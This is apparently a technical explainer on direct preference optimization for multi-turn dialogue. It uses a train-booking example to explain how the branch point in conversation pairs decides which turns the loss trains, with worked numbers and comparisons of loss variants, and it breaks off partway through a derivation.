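# Choosing the branch point in dialogue preference pairs, and which turns the training reaches

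## Preference pairs that share the opening of a conversation

A preference pair is two texts written for the same starting point, one of which people, or a model in their place, have marked as better. The better text is called "chosen" and the worse "rejected". In the simplest case, the starting point is a question and the texts are two answers to it. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, train a model on such pairs once it can write fluently, to make the preferred kind of reply more likely.

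A pair can also consist of two versions of one conversation that start identically and then differ. Each assistant message counts as one turn, and the branch point is the first turn where the versions differ. The identical part before it is the shared prefix, and each version's text from the branch point on is its continuation. The location of the branch point matters a good deal, partly because of the formula used in training.

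### The loss

Before 2023 learning from preferences usually took two stages. Developers first fitted a reward model, a separate network that predicts which of two texts people would prefer. They then trained the language model by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a score, to write texts that the reward model rated highly, with a penalty for drifting far from the original model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one loss on the pairs themselves pursues the same objective without a reward model or any trial and error. (A loss is the number that training tries to make small.) For a single pair, the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO, is

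$$L = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right]$$

where $x$ is the starting point, $y_c$ the chosen text and $y_r$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability of a text under the model in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ its probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the same model from before DPO began. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

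A text's log-ratio is its log probability under the model in training minus its log probability under the reference model. It is positive if training has made the text more likely. Subtracting the rejected text's log-ratio from the chosen text's and multiplying the difference by the constant $\beta$ gives the margin $m$. The loss decreases as the margin increases.

At the start the two models are the same, so both log-ratios and the margin are zero, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 at a margin of 2 and rises to 2.13 at a margin of −2. Rafailov and colleagues' gradient (the direction and strength of each training step) weights each pair by $\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.5 at the start, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.88 at a margin of −2. As a result, pairs that the model already orders correctly have less and less effect.

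The formula assumes the Bradley-Terry model of human preference, in which the chance that someone prefers one text to another depends only on the difference between the two texts' rewards. Rafailov and colleagues combined this assumption with the known result that the best model under the drift penalty is the reference model with each text's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Solving for the reward gives $\beta$ times the text's log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the starting point $x$. The two texts in a pair need the same $x$ so that this term, which nobody can compute in practice, cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

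A large value of the constant $\beta$ keeps the model near the reference and a small one lets it stray, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training. A margin of 2 needs a gap of 2 between the log-ratios if $\beta$ is 1, but a gap of 20 if $\beta$ is 0.1. A gap of 20 is a factor of nearly 500 million in relative probability, though spread over two replies of a hundred tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one), it is a shift of roughly 10% per token. Lambert also warns that the loss depends only on the gap, so the model can lower the loss by making the rejected text much less likely while the chosen text becomes somewhat less likely too.

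When a preference pair consists of conversations instead of single replies, $y_c$ and $y_r$ each contain several turns. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives the probability of a text as a product over its tokens, so the text's log-ratio is a sum. For a conversation, the sum runs over the assistant's turns, and the user's messages are context for those turns. A turn that is the same in both conversations adds the same amount to both sums and cancels.

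In *SDPO*, a paper on training agents for social dialogue, Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) extend the derivation to many turns and find that each turn adds its own copy of the incomputable term. The copies are all equal, so they cancel in the margin if both members of the pair have the same number of turns. Otherwise some remain, and the derivation alone does not show whether these do much harm in practice.

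### One verdict for four turns

For example, a user wants a train ticket, and the assistant needs four turns to sell one. At turn 1 the assistant asks where the journey begins and ends. The user says Lyon to Paris, in the morning, but gives no date. At turn 2 the assistant can ask which day the user wants to travel, or it can assume tomorrow and list tomorrow's trains. The user wants to go on Friday, three days from now.

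If the assistant asks, it lists Friday's trains in turn 3 and confirms the booking in turn 4. If it assumes, the user picks the 8:04 from the list without noticing the date, the assistant settles the seat in turn 3 and confirms a ticket for the wrong day in turn 4, and the user complains. In a preference pair made from these two conversations, the one with the question is chosen and the one with the assumption is rejected.

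Models often fail to ask for information they need. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) examined 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant and found that more than half lacked critical information. Models asked for it in fewer than 11% of those cases, and larger models did not clearly do better than small ones. Failing to ask can seriously hurt performance. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave fifteen models the same tasks either as one complete instruction or in pieces over several turns from a simulated user. Average performance was 90% with the complete instruction and 65% with the pieces. The causes they list include early assumptions about missing details and too much reliance on the models' own earlier answers. The models tested are now old and the users were simulated, so the size of the drop may not carry over to current systems.

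The wrong date is awkward for training because the error happens at turn 2 but comes to light at turn 4. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) makes the general point that an early assumption shapes every later turn and surfaces, if at all, only in the final answer. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, describe a case much like the train one, in which an assistant takes "not before 6 p.m." to mean before 6 p.m. and proposes a flight that the user rejects. The rejection shows that the flight was wrong, but not which earlier exchange the assistant misread.

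Credit assignment means working out which turn made a conversation end well or badly. Only one of the four turns in the failed booking was at fault, and turn 3, about the seat, was good. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment in reinforcement learning for language models, describes how a single score at the end gives one early wrong action the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it.

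Guessing where the error lies also works poorly. Morosini and colleagues planted errors in the assistant's record of what users wanted, using booking dialogues from MultiWOZ, a standard dataset. Always picking the first entry in the record found an error 53% of the time, and always picking the last did so 51% of the time. Their own method reached 76%, but it used a complete list of everything the user could possibly have wanted, which few open conversations have.

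Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, argue against the obvious remedy of having people judge each turn as it comes. Their example is almost exactly the choice at turn 2. A chatbot should usually answer a query directly, but when it lacks information, asking a question may be better. A rater cannot tell which is better without reading the rest of the conversation to see how the user responds, what the chatbot then does, and whether the conversation reaches its goal.

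Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that models learned to assume what the user means because turns were judged in isolation, where an immediate answer looks more complete than a question. They simulated the user's answer to each clarifying question, let the model reply once more, and preferred the first response that led to the right final answer for the most users. Models trained on these labels beat models trained on ordinary ones by 4 to 5% on F1, which measures how well a set of answers matches the expected set. The gain is modest and comes from short factual questions with simulated users, but it supports the idea that a turn's value depends partly on what comes after it.

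### Rollouts and Q-values

That idea has a precise form. Start from the moment before turn 2, fix one of the two replies, and let the assistant and a real or simulated user play the conversation on to its end. Each such playing-out is a rollout. Give the final result a score, say 1 for a ticket on the right day and 0 for anything else. The Q-value of a reply is the score to expect on average if the assistant gives that reply now and afterwards behaves as it currently does. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, define both terms for dialogue in this way, and note that returning to an earlier moment, often a strong assumption in reinforcement learning, is trivial with text: one feeds the model the transcript up to that moment. (This works for the assistant. A real user cannot forget the first attempt, so in practice the user is usually a simulation.)

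Suppose that asking for the date leads to the right ticket in 9 rollouts out of 10, and assuming "tomorrow" does so in 3 out of 10, because some users do want tomorrow and some catch the mistake in time. The Q-values are then about 0.9 and 0.3, so asking is better by 0.6. If we compare only one rollout of each reply, asking scores higher in 63% of comparisons, the two tie in 34%, and assuming scores higher in 3%. A dataset built from single rollouts therefore contains some pairs with the wrong label, even when the scoring is perfect.

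A Q-value also depends on how the assistant behaves in later turns. If the assistant learned to read the date back to the user before taking payment, the Q-value of assuming the date at turn 2 would go up, even though that reply had not changed.

In *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2026) compute Q-values from scores given throughout a simulated coaching session rather than only at the end. A language model scores every turn, and the Q-value of a reply is its own score plus a discounted average of the Q-values of whatever followed. In their example, an open question to the client may earn only a moderate score itself, yet it can draw out a reason for change that makes the coach's next turns much stronger.

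### Whole conversations, branched conversations, single replies

The train booking can yield a preference pair in three ways, which differ in how much text the two members share and how much comes after the difference.

A whole-conversation pair sets one complete conversation against another that began from the same request. *Playpen* (2025), an environment in which models learn by playing dialogue games, includes a variant called "DPO Dialogue" that matches successful games with failed games from the same initial state, yielding about 10,000 pairs. Such pairs are easy to collect because existing logs are enough. Ma and colleagues name two drawbacks. First, every turn in the losing conversation counts as bad, including turns without any error, such as the seat question at turn 3. Second, the other party may behave differently from the start. If the user in the successful booking mentioned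 Friday in the first message, the assistant never faced the choice, so its success is little evidence of how to handle it.

A branched pair shares turn 1 and the user's answer to it, splits at turn 2, and continues both versions to the end. Both versions start from the same gap in the same user's request, so the user's opening can't explain why one went better. This makes it easier to tell which turn made the difference, but one label still covers turns 2, 3 and 4 of the rejected version. Gao and colleagues show that the difference between the two final scores is an unbiased estimate of the difference between the Q-values of the two replies at the branch point, so it is right on average, however noisy any one pair may be.

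A single-reply pair fixes the history up to turn 2 and compares only the question and the assumption. *Playpen* also builds such pairs, which it calls "DPO Turn", and has about 86,000 of them because every turn of a successful game can supply one. Only the reply itself can be credited or penalized in the loss. The difficulty moves to labeling, because the pair has no later turns to show that the question is better. Later turns can still inform the label without being included in the pair. Long and colleagues do this by ranking several replies to the same history by Q-value and training on the replies alone, and Zhang and colleagues' simulated answers serve the same purpose.

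The text included in the loss and the evidence used for the label are separate choices. In a branched pair they largely coincide, because training changes the same turns that determined the score.

Unlike the train example, a real log of a failed booking doesn't come with the mistake marked. Splitting the log at turn 3 leaves the wrong date in both versions, so training can at best teach the assistant to notice the mistake and correct it. Splitting it at turn 1 gives something close to two whole conversations again, with the harmless question about stations back in the comparison. Whoever builds the pairs has to choose where to split, usually without knowing which turn went wrong, and that choice also determines which turns training can change.

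## Why shared turns drop out of the loss, and what still reaches them

A few lines of algebra are enough to show that shared turns cancel out of the DPO loss, but the cancellation depends on conditions that careless training code can violate, as several DPO variants do by design.

### The subtraction

Number the assistant's tokens in the chosen conversation $c_1, \dots, c_M$ and those in the rejected conversation $r_1, \dots, r_N$. Every token has a context, which is all the text before it, including the user's messages. If $h^c_i$ is the context of $c_i$ and $h^r_i$ the context of $r_i$, the two log-ratios are

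$$S_c=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(c_i\mid h^c_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c_i\mid h^c_i)},\qquad S_r=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(r_i\mid h^r_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(r_i\mid h^r_i)}$$

and the margin is $m=\beta(S_c-S_r)$. Ma and colleagues trace this plain extension of DPO to an earlier method called ETO, which sums over the agent's turns in the same way.

Now suppose that the first $k$ assistant tokens match, along with every user message up to that point. For each $i \le k$ the token is the same and its context is the same, so the model in training gives the same probability in both sums, and so does the reference model. Term $i$ of $S_c$ equals term $i$ of $S_r$. What remains is

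$$m=\beta\left[\sum_{i=k+1}^{M}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(c_i\mid h^c_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c_i\mid h^c_i)}-\sum_{i=k+1}^{N}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(r_i\mid h^r_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(r_i\mid h^r_i)}\right]$$

The shared terms are equal whatever the model's weights happen to be, and this settles the gradient as well. Two quantities that agree at one point can have different slopes there, but two quantities that agree everywhere cannot. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-(1-\sigma(m))$, and the frozen reference model has no gradient, so

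$$\nabla_\theta L=-\beta\,(1-\sigma(m))\left[\sum_{i=k+1}^{M}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(c_i\mid h^c_i)-\sum_{i=k+1}^{N}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(r_i\mid h^r_i)\right]$$

A training step moves against the gradient, raising the probability of the chosen continuation's tokens and lowering the probability of the rejected continuation's tokens. The factor $1-\sigma(m)$ is the pair weight $\sigma(-m)$ from the previous section. This single weight multiplies the gradient contribution of every token after the split, whichever turn the token belongs to.

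Shared turns cancel in any loss where the probabilities of the model being trained appear only as the log probability of the chosen text minus that of the rejected text. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines this family of losses. Besides DPO, it includes IPO, SLiC and REBEL, which replace DPO's curve with other functions of the same difference.

### The ticket example in numbers

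Suppose that, partway through training, the four turns of the two ticket conversations have the following log-ratios. The numbers are invented.

| Turn | Chosen | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: asks for the stations (shared) | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| 2: asks for the date / assumes tomorrow | −0.4 | +0.5 | −0.9 |
| 3: settles the seat | +0.2 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| 4: confirms the booking | +0.1 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
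| Sum | +0.2 | +0.6 | −0.4 |

At turn 2, the model has so far moved in the wrong direction from the reference model. The question about the date is about a third less likely than it was under the reference model (a log-ratio of −0.4), and the assumption is about 65% more likely (+0.5). With $\beta$ at 0.1, the margin is −0.04, the loss is 0.713, and the factor $\beta(1-\sigma(m))$ that scales the gradient is 0.051.

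Leaving turn 1 out changes the sums to −0.1 and +0.3. Their difference is still −0.4, so the margin, the loss and the factor all stay the same. They would also stay the same if turn 1 had a log-ratio of −5 in both conversations, meaning the model had almost stopped asking for the stations.

The factor of 0.051 applies to turns 2, 3 and 4, so the update pushes down the harmless seat question in the rejected conversation with the same factor as the mistaken assumption.

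If the split came at turn 3 instead, the assumption would contribute +0.5 to each sum and cancel. The reply that caused the problem would get no training signal from the loss, however many such pairs the dataset held.

### Where the split begins, and whose words count

The split falls at the first token that differs, which may be partway through the branch turn. If one version of turn 2 begins "Sure! Which day" and the other begins "Sure! Here are tomorrow's trains", the shared "Sure!" still cancels, and training begins at "Which" and "Here".

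After the split, turns no longer cancel, even if their wording is identical. Suppose turn 3 reads "Window or aisle?" in both versions, but follows a conversation about Friday in the chosen version and a list of tomorrow's trains in the rejected one. Because of this difference in context, the model gives the same words different probabilities, which is how turn 3 can have log-ratios of +0.2 and 0.0. The gradients also differ. They may largely cancel if the contexts are similar, but they are not guaranteed to cancel completely.

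In *Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots*, Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a model to prefer a short rewritten chain of reasoning to the longer chains it came from. They argue that the update acts exactly at the positions where the chains differ. They are right that it doesn't act on the words before the first difference, but they overlook that it still acts on sentences that both chains contain after that point.

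The sums above contain only the assistant's tokens. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, which derives a loss for agents that shop on a simulated website or carry out household tasks in a text game. The probability of an interaction is the product of the probabilities of the agent's choices and the environment's responses. The environment responds with the same probabilities whether the agent is the model in training or the reference model, so its factors cancel in the ratio of the two models' probabilities. In a dialogue the user is the environment, so the user's tokens drop out in the same way.

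Training code needs a mask, a list of zeros and ones that removes the user's tokens from the sum. Without it, the code adds up the probabilities that the language model assigns to the user's words, which aren't the user's real probabilities and change during training. Everything before the split cancels, including user messages, so the mask matters only from the first user message after the split.

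In the ticket example, the rejected conversation ends with a complaint. If the code scored the complaint, training could lower the loss just by making that text less likely. A log-ratio of −3 on the complaint would raise the margin from −0.04 to 0.26 and lower the loss from 0.713 to 0.572, but the assistant would be just as likely to assume tomorrow.

### Shared turns as context

The shared turns stay in the training data, and the model has to process them to compute the later probabilities. Ordinary training code processes them twice because it lays out the pair as two full texts. In *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing*, Wang and Hegde (2024) avoid this repetition by putting the shared text, the chosen reply and the rejected reply into one sequence and preventing the model from using the chosen reply when it processes the rejected one. This works because a language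 model computes its internal values for a token only from that token and the ones before it, so the values for the shared text are identical in both members of the pair.

If the shared part has length $p$ and each continuation has length $c$, the largest possible speed-up from processing the shared part once instead of twice is $2(p+c)/(p+2c)$, assuming running time is proportional to length. On Capybara, a set of multi-turn chats in which the shared part is typically 1.59 times as long as a reply, the formula gives 1.44. Wang and Hegde measured 1.42 against a faster standard implementation. On short conversations, where fixed overhead takes up more of the running time, they gained as little as 7%. For a conversation of four equal stretches of text, the maximum speed-up is 1.14 if it branches after the first stretch and 1.6 if it branches after the third, so later branch points take less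 time to train on. Processing the shared part once doesn't change the result of training, because the loss and its gradient are the same either way.

The gradient also passes through the shared text. When training raises the probability of the date question at turn 2, part of the adjustment goes to the weights that process turn 1 and the user's answer to it. The model learns, as intended, to read "Lyon to Paris, in the morning" as a request with no date.

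Training on turn 2 can also change how the model writes turn 1, because the same weights produce both. A model that has learned to ask more at turn 2 might start asking for the date along with the stations at turn 1, which would be welcome, or it might open every conversation with a list of questions. Neither change at turn 1 would affect the margin or the loss on these pairs.

The reference model doesn't directly constrain the shared opening turns either. It enters the loss only through the log-ratios, and the log-ratios for those turns cancel completely. A large $\beta$ can constrain them only indirectly, by keeping changes to the weights small.

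DPO's effect on text outside its pairs can be partly measured. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, compared token probabilities on a held-out set before and after DPO. Probabilities generally fell, and a small share of tokens changed a great deal. That share grew as $\beta$ shrank. Their two 7-billion-parameter models did best on an instruction-following benchmark with $\beta$ at 0.01 and 0.02, well below the usual 0.1. At 0.005, one model's score dropped sharply and the other stopped producing usable text. They tested single replies, so applying the result to unscored opening turns is an extrapolation, but it gives no reason to expect the probabilities of those turns to stay the same.

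### Losses in which shared turns do not cancel

The shared tokens cancel only if they have the same weight in both sums. They don't cancel in a loss that weights tokens according to the length of their text, or in one that does more than compare the two texts in a pair.

SimPO is the simplest case. It drops the reference model and scores each text by its average log probability per token instead of the sum (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*). Suppose the chosen conversation has 300 assistant tokens, the rejected one has 400, and they share the first 100. Each shared token has a weight of 1/300 on the chosen side and 1/400 on the rejected side. The difference is 1/1200, so the update pushes up the probability of each shared token, a quarter as hard as it does for each token in the chosen continuation. If the chosen conversation were longer than the rejected one,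 the update would push the shared tokens down.

KTO trains on single texts marked good or bad, so its loss has no subtraction to cancel the shared turns. If both members of a branched pair go into the data separately, the good one raises the probability of the shared turns and the bad one lowers it, and these effects cancel only if their strengths match. ORPO adds an imitation term that raises the probability of the whole chosen text, including the shared turns, whether or not those turns were good.

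Shi and colleagues derived DMPO, a loss for agents, to remove the incomputable term that can remain in the margin when the two conversations have unequal numbers of turns. They replaced the usual penalty on changes to individual replies with a penalty on changes to how often the model reaches a given situation and gives a given reply there. This turns the incomputable term into a single constant for all turns. They then divided each conversation's total by a measure of its length, so that the constant appears exactly once for each conversation and cancels.

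The price is a weight on every turn that depends on the length of the conversation. With turns counted from $t=0$, $T$ turns in all, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, the weight is

$$\phi(t,T)=\frac{\gamma^{t}\,(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^{T}}$$

The weight on turn $t$ is the share of the discounted total, $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots$, that belongs to turn $t$ and the turns after it. The first turn always has a weight of 1, so it still cancels. The second turn's weight depends on the number of turns, so it doesn't cancel when the two dialogues differ in length. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, the discounted total for three turns is 1.75, of which 0.75 belongs to the second and later turns, so the second turn's weight is 0.429. For five turns it is 0.484.

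Suppose the assistant asks for the date at turn 2 in both versions, and they split at turn 3. The better version ends there, and the worse one continues to turn 5. The shared question enters the margin with a net weight of 0.429 minus 0.484, or −0.055, so training makes the good question less likely. This effect is not negligible, since the chosen reply at turn 3 has a weight of only 0.143. If the better version were the longer one, training would make the question more likely, and if both had the same number of turns, the question's two weights would cancel.

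Ma and colleagues give the DMPO weight without the factor $\gamma^t$, which yields 0.857 and 0.968 for the same two cases. Shi and colleagues' derivation includes the factor, and the later *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026), which uses DMPO to train command-line agents, gives the same formula as Shi and colleagues with turns counted from 1. Omitting the factor doubles the second turn's weights but doesn't change the direction of the push.

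Ma and colleagues also object to the derivation. They argue that it counts the discount twice and gives no proof for dividing by length, and they avoid the issue by comparing stretches with equal numbers of turns. In their social-dialogue benchmark, DMPO and the unweighted ETO loss scored 8.28 and 8.29 out of 10 for reaching the conversational goal. That comparison used whole conversations sampled from scratch, so it doesn't show what the weights do to a shared opening.

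Shared tokens still cancel under some weightings by position. Shao and colleagues multiply the log-ratio of the token at position $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1. A shared token has the same position in both texts, so it gets the same weight in both and cancels. But if the count starts at the beginning of the conversation and the split comes 300 tokens in, a $\gamma$ of 0.98 gives the first differing token a weight of about 0.002, and the pair has almost no effect on training.

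*Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (Oi, Ukai and colleagues, 2026) applies the Bradley-Terry model to each successive piece of the two texts instead of to the texts as wholes. The loss becomes a sum of DPO-like terms, one per piece, so each piece has its own margin and its own factor instead of sharing a single factor across the whole pair. Applied to whole turns in the ticket example, with $\beta$ at 1 to make the effect visible, the method would give the strongest correction to turn 2, where the model is most wrong. The factors would be 0.71 for turn 2, 0.45 for turn 3 and 0.43 for turn 4, while ordinary DPO would give 0.60 to all three.

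In the experiments, the pieces are much smaller than turns. When each piece is one token, a shared token is compared with itself and adds a constant log 2 to the loss, with no gradient. The preferred version cuts each text into a fixed number of equal pieces, usually 256, so piece length depends on text length and shared tokens can land in different pieces. For example, if texts of 400 and 600 tokens share their first 200 tokens and each is cut into four pieces, tokens 101 to 150 fall in the second piece of the shorter text but the first piece of the longer one. These tokens enter two different terms with opposite signs, and their gradients cancel only while the two terms have the same factor, as they do at the start of training. The mismatch should be small, but it lets training reach turns that ordinary DPO does not train.

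On grade-school maths problems, the 256-piece version raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, from 64.4% to 68.1%. Cutting each text into two pieces gave 64.3%, no better than DPO. Oi and colleagues suspect this is because the cuts fall at arbitrary places when there are so few of them. They did not cut at the boundaries between turns, which would be the least arbitrary places to cut a conversation.

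Most of these exceptions disappear if the software treats the shared turns as part of the prompt $x$ and scores only the continuations. SimPO then divides by the lengths of the continuations, KTO and ORPO no longer score the shared turns, and DMPO counts the branch turn as turn 0, with a weight of 1 in both conversations. The choice doesn't change the DPO loss, which may be why it is easy to overlook. Wang and Hegde's code, which builds on the open-source library TRL, takes the starting position of each reply as an input, so the result depends on whether the prepared data put the boundary at the first user message or at the branch point. If the boundary is at the start of the branch turn, the exceptions can still apply to any identical words at the beginning of that turn.

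### What training does at the split

Lambert warns that, within the continuation, the gap between the two members of a pair can grow while the chosen reply becomes less likely. In the ticket example, if the log-ratio fell from −0.4 to −1.0 for the date question and from +0.5 to −3.0 for the assumption, the margin would rise from −0.04 to 0.25 and the loss would fall from 0.713 to 0.576, but the question would be 45% less likely than before. Because the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1, some third reply would have to become more likely.

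Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement. Earlier researchers had attributed it to complicated data or limited models, so Razin and colleagues tested a very simple setting, a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it went to harmless variants such as "yes" without the capital. The harmful cases arose when the preferred and rejected answers had similar meanings.

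The effect also appeared with realistic data. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals to unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate on a safety benchmark from 74.4% to 33.4%. The paper traces displacement to pairs whose two members have similar internal representations in the model. Removing the pairs with the most similar members prevented this drop, and worked better than adding an imitation term to the loss.

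This bears on branched pairs in two ways. The situation at the first differing token closely resembles the one-token experiments, because both candidates follow the same context and compete for the same probability. The two continuations also usually share a topic and often much of their wording, so they may well be more similar than two answers written from scratch. None of these experiments tested branched conversations, so the size of the risk is unknown. In the ticket example, it would be harmless for probability to move from "Which day would you like to travel?" to "What date?", but harmful for it to move to a list of today's trains.

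Later results suggest that displacement depends on the form of the loss. Oi and colleagues report that with their piecewise loss, the chosen texts became more probable throughout training and the rejected texts less probable, and that this pattern was clearer with finer pieces. The results come from their own training runs, which didn't include conversations with a shared opening.

Every token after the split shares a common factor, but training does not change them all equally. Shao and colleagues compared three open chat models, of 8 to 12 billion parameters, with their DPO-trained versions. At each position in a reply, they measured the gap between the two versions' next-token probabilities. The gap was largest at the start of the reply and shrank steadily after that.

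They attribute this to the model's confidence in later tokens, which already have high probabilities, up to about 0.9, because the words before them leave little choice. The gradient of a token's log probability with respect to the score the model gives that token is 1 minus its probability. This gradient is 0.1 for a token at 0.9 and 0.5 for a token at 0.5, before the pair's factor multiplies both. Their method, which weights early tokens even more heavily, improved on DPO by 5.9 to 8.8 points on one chat benchmark and 3.3 to 9.7 on another.

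These measurements were made on single replies. In a branched conversation, the model can start each later turn in several ways, so the change may peak again at every turn instead of fading over the whole continuation. At the branch turn, at least, most of the learning probably falls on the few words that decide between asking and assuming, or on words that decide something else if the branch is at the wrong turn.

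## Branching at the turn judged to be the mistake

The most obvious rule for picking the branch point is to read a failed conversation, identify the turn that went wrong and split there. The rejected continuation then begins with the mistake, so DPO can train against it, while the sound turns before it are in the shared prefix, which cancels out of the loss. The rule works only if the reader, usually another language model, can find the mistake.

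### The first wrong step of a solution

An early version of the rule comes from mathematics. Step-DPO (Lai and colleagues, 2024) trains on solutions written in steps. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe how it makes a pair in *Full-Step-DPO*. A person or GPT-4 marks the first incorrect step of a wrong solution. The correct steps before it become the shared prefix, and the pair sets one correct next step against the incorrect one. Later steps stay out of the loss, which is otherwise ordinary DPO. This is meant to avoid penalizing the correct opening steps of a solution that went wrong later.

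Wrong solutions often have a substantial correct opening to protect. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,000 wrong solutions that a model wrote during training and found at least one correct step before the first error in 88% of them. On average, the correct opening made up 34% of the solution.

They also tested whether such openings are worth continuing. For each of 30 competition problems they drew 32 solutions, cut each wrong one off just before its first error, and drew 32 continuations from each cut. On 8 problems every original solution failed but at least one continuation succeeded. Part of this may come from the extra attempts, because a problem with 32 failures got up to 1,024 continuations. A model that solves a problem in 0.3% of fresh attempts has a 91% chance of failing 32 times in a row, but only a 5% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row.

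One of two objections to Step-DPO comes from *CPL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which accepts that pairs made at the first error may be more accurate but argues that the rule explores too little of the space of possible solutions. Such pairs exist only where a sampled solution went wrong, so the model never compares two sound steps of which one is more promising. *CPL* instead builds a tree of possible plans for each problem, with several candidate next steps at each point, and pairs candidates that follow the same opening according to their estimated value. The trained model improved by 10.5% and 6.5% on two standard sets of maths problems, but the baseline is the model before any of this training, so the gains don't show how much the first-error rule limits performance.

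Xu and colleagues object that Step-DPO ignores every step except one. Their method keeps whole solutions and gives each step its own weight in the gradient. A separate scoring model rates each step with a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1. In the chosen solution the weight of step $i$ is $\alpha_i^{c}$, and in the rejected one it is $\alpha_i^{r}$:

$$\alpha_i^{c}=\frac{e^{\kappa r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\kappa r_j}},\qquad \alpha_i^{r}=\frac{e^{-\kappa r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\kappa r_j}}$$

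The constant $\kappa$ controls how much the scores matter. Training pushes up the best steps of the chosen solution hardest and pushes down the worst steps of the rejected one hardest, so nobody has to pick out one step as the mistake. The scores don't need human labels. Xu and colleagues have the model write 32 solutions to each problem, and they label every step of a solution good if its final answer is right and bad if it is wrong. Many steps get the wrong label this way, and the method relies on having many solutions to average out the errors. Xu and colleagues report that the method beat both DPO and Step-DPO on four base models.

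Their pairs come from separately written solutions. If the two members shared an opening, it would not cancel under this weighting. Suppose the scoring model in the ticket example gives 0.9 to all four turns of the chosen conversation. In the rejected one, it gives 0.9 to the shared turn 1 and 0.3 to each turn after the wrong assumption. With $\kappa$ at 1, turn 1 has a weight of 0.25 on the chosen side and about 0.155 on the rejected side. The update therefore makes the question about stations more likely, with a net weight a little over a third of that on the question about the date. This helps if the opening turn is good, but it depends on the scoring model rating the opening correctly.

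### Replaying a failed social dialogue

A negotiation can end badly without containing a false statement, so its mistake is harder to locate than the first false step in a flawed proof. Ma and colleagues had this problem when they built SDPO, and they used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to judge which turn was the mistake.

Ma and colleagues tested their method on SOTOPIA, a benchmark in which two agents with assigned characters and private goals talk to each other and may have to bargain, cooperate or compete. GPT-4o scores each agent from 0 to 10 for reaching its goal and from −5 to 5 for the conversation's effect on the relationship. They first trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to imitate conversations by the stronger GPT-4-turbo, a stage they call behavioural cloning. The cloned agent then talked with a copy of itself and with GPT-4o in a separate set of training scenarios. Every conversation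 in which it scored below 7 for its goal became a candidate for the rejected side of a preference pair.

GPT-4o reads the failed conversation and names one of the agent's turns as the mistake. The agent replays the conversation five times, from just before that turn to the end. The pipeline keeps the replay with the highest goal score, using the relationship score to break ties. If that replay beats the failed conversation on either score, the two form a pair. Otherwise, the pipeline drops the case. GPT-4o then reads both versions and marks the stretch of the replay, starting at the branch turn, that made it better. The pipeline takes a stretch of equal length from the failed conversation, starting at the same place, and the loss covers only these two stretches. An SDPO pair has a branch point, where the versions split, and an end point, after which the text is left out of the loss.

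This produced 1,019 pairs, 89% of which had stretches of length three. All the lengths are odd, apparently because they include the other party's messages, so a length of three would mean two agent turns with one reply between them.

The equal lengths are there to cancel the unknown constant that each turn adds to its side's total, but the rest of the derivation has a gap. Ma and colleagues define the reward of a turn through the probability of reaching that point in the conversation and giving that reply there. This probability includes every earlier choice the agent made. If $\ell_j$ is the log-ratio of turn $j$, the reward of turn $t$ contains $\ell_j$ for every $j$ up to $t$. Adding up the rewards of a segment with $n$ turns that starts at turn $e$ gives

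$$\sum_{t=e}^{e+n-1}\;\sum_{j\le t}\ell_j \;=\; n\sum_{j<e}\ell_j\;+\sum_{j=e}^{e+n-1}(e+n-j)\,\ell_j$$

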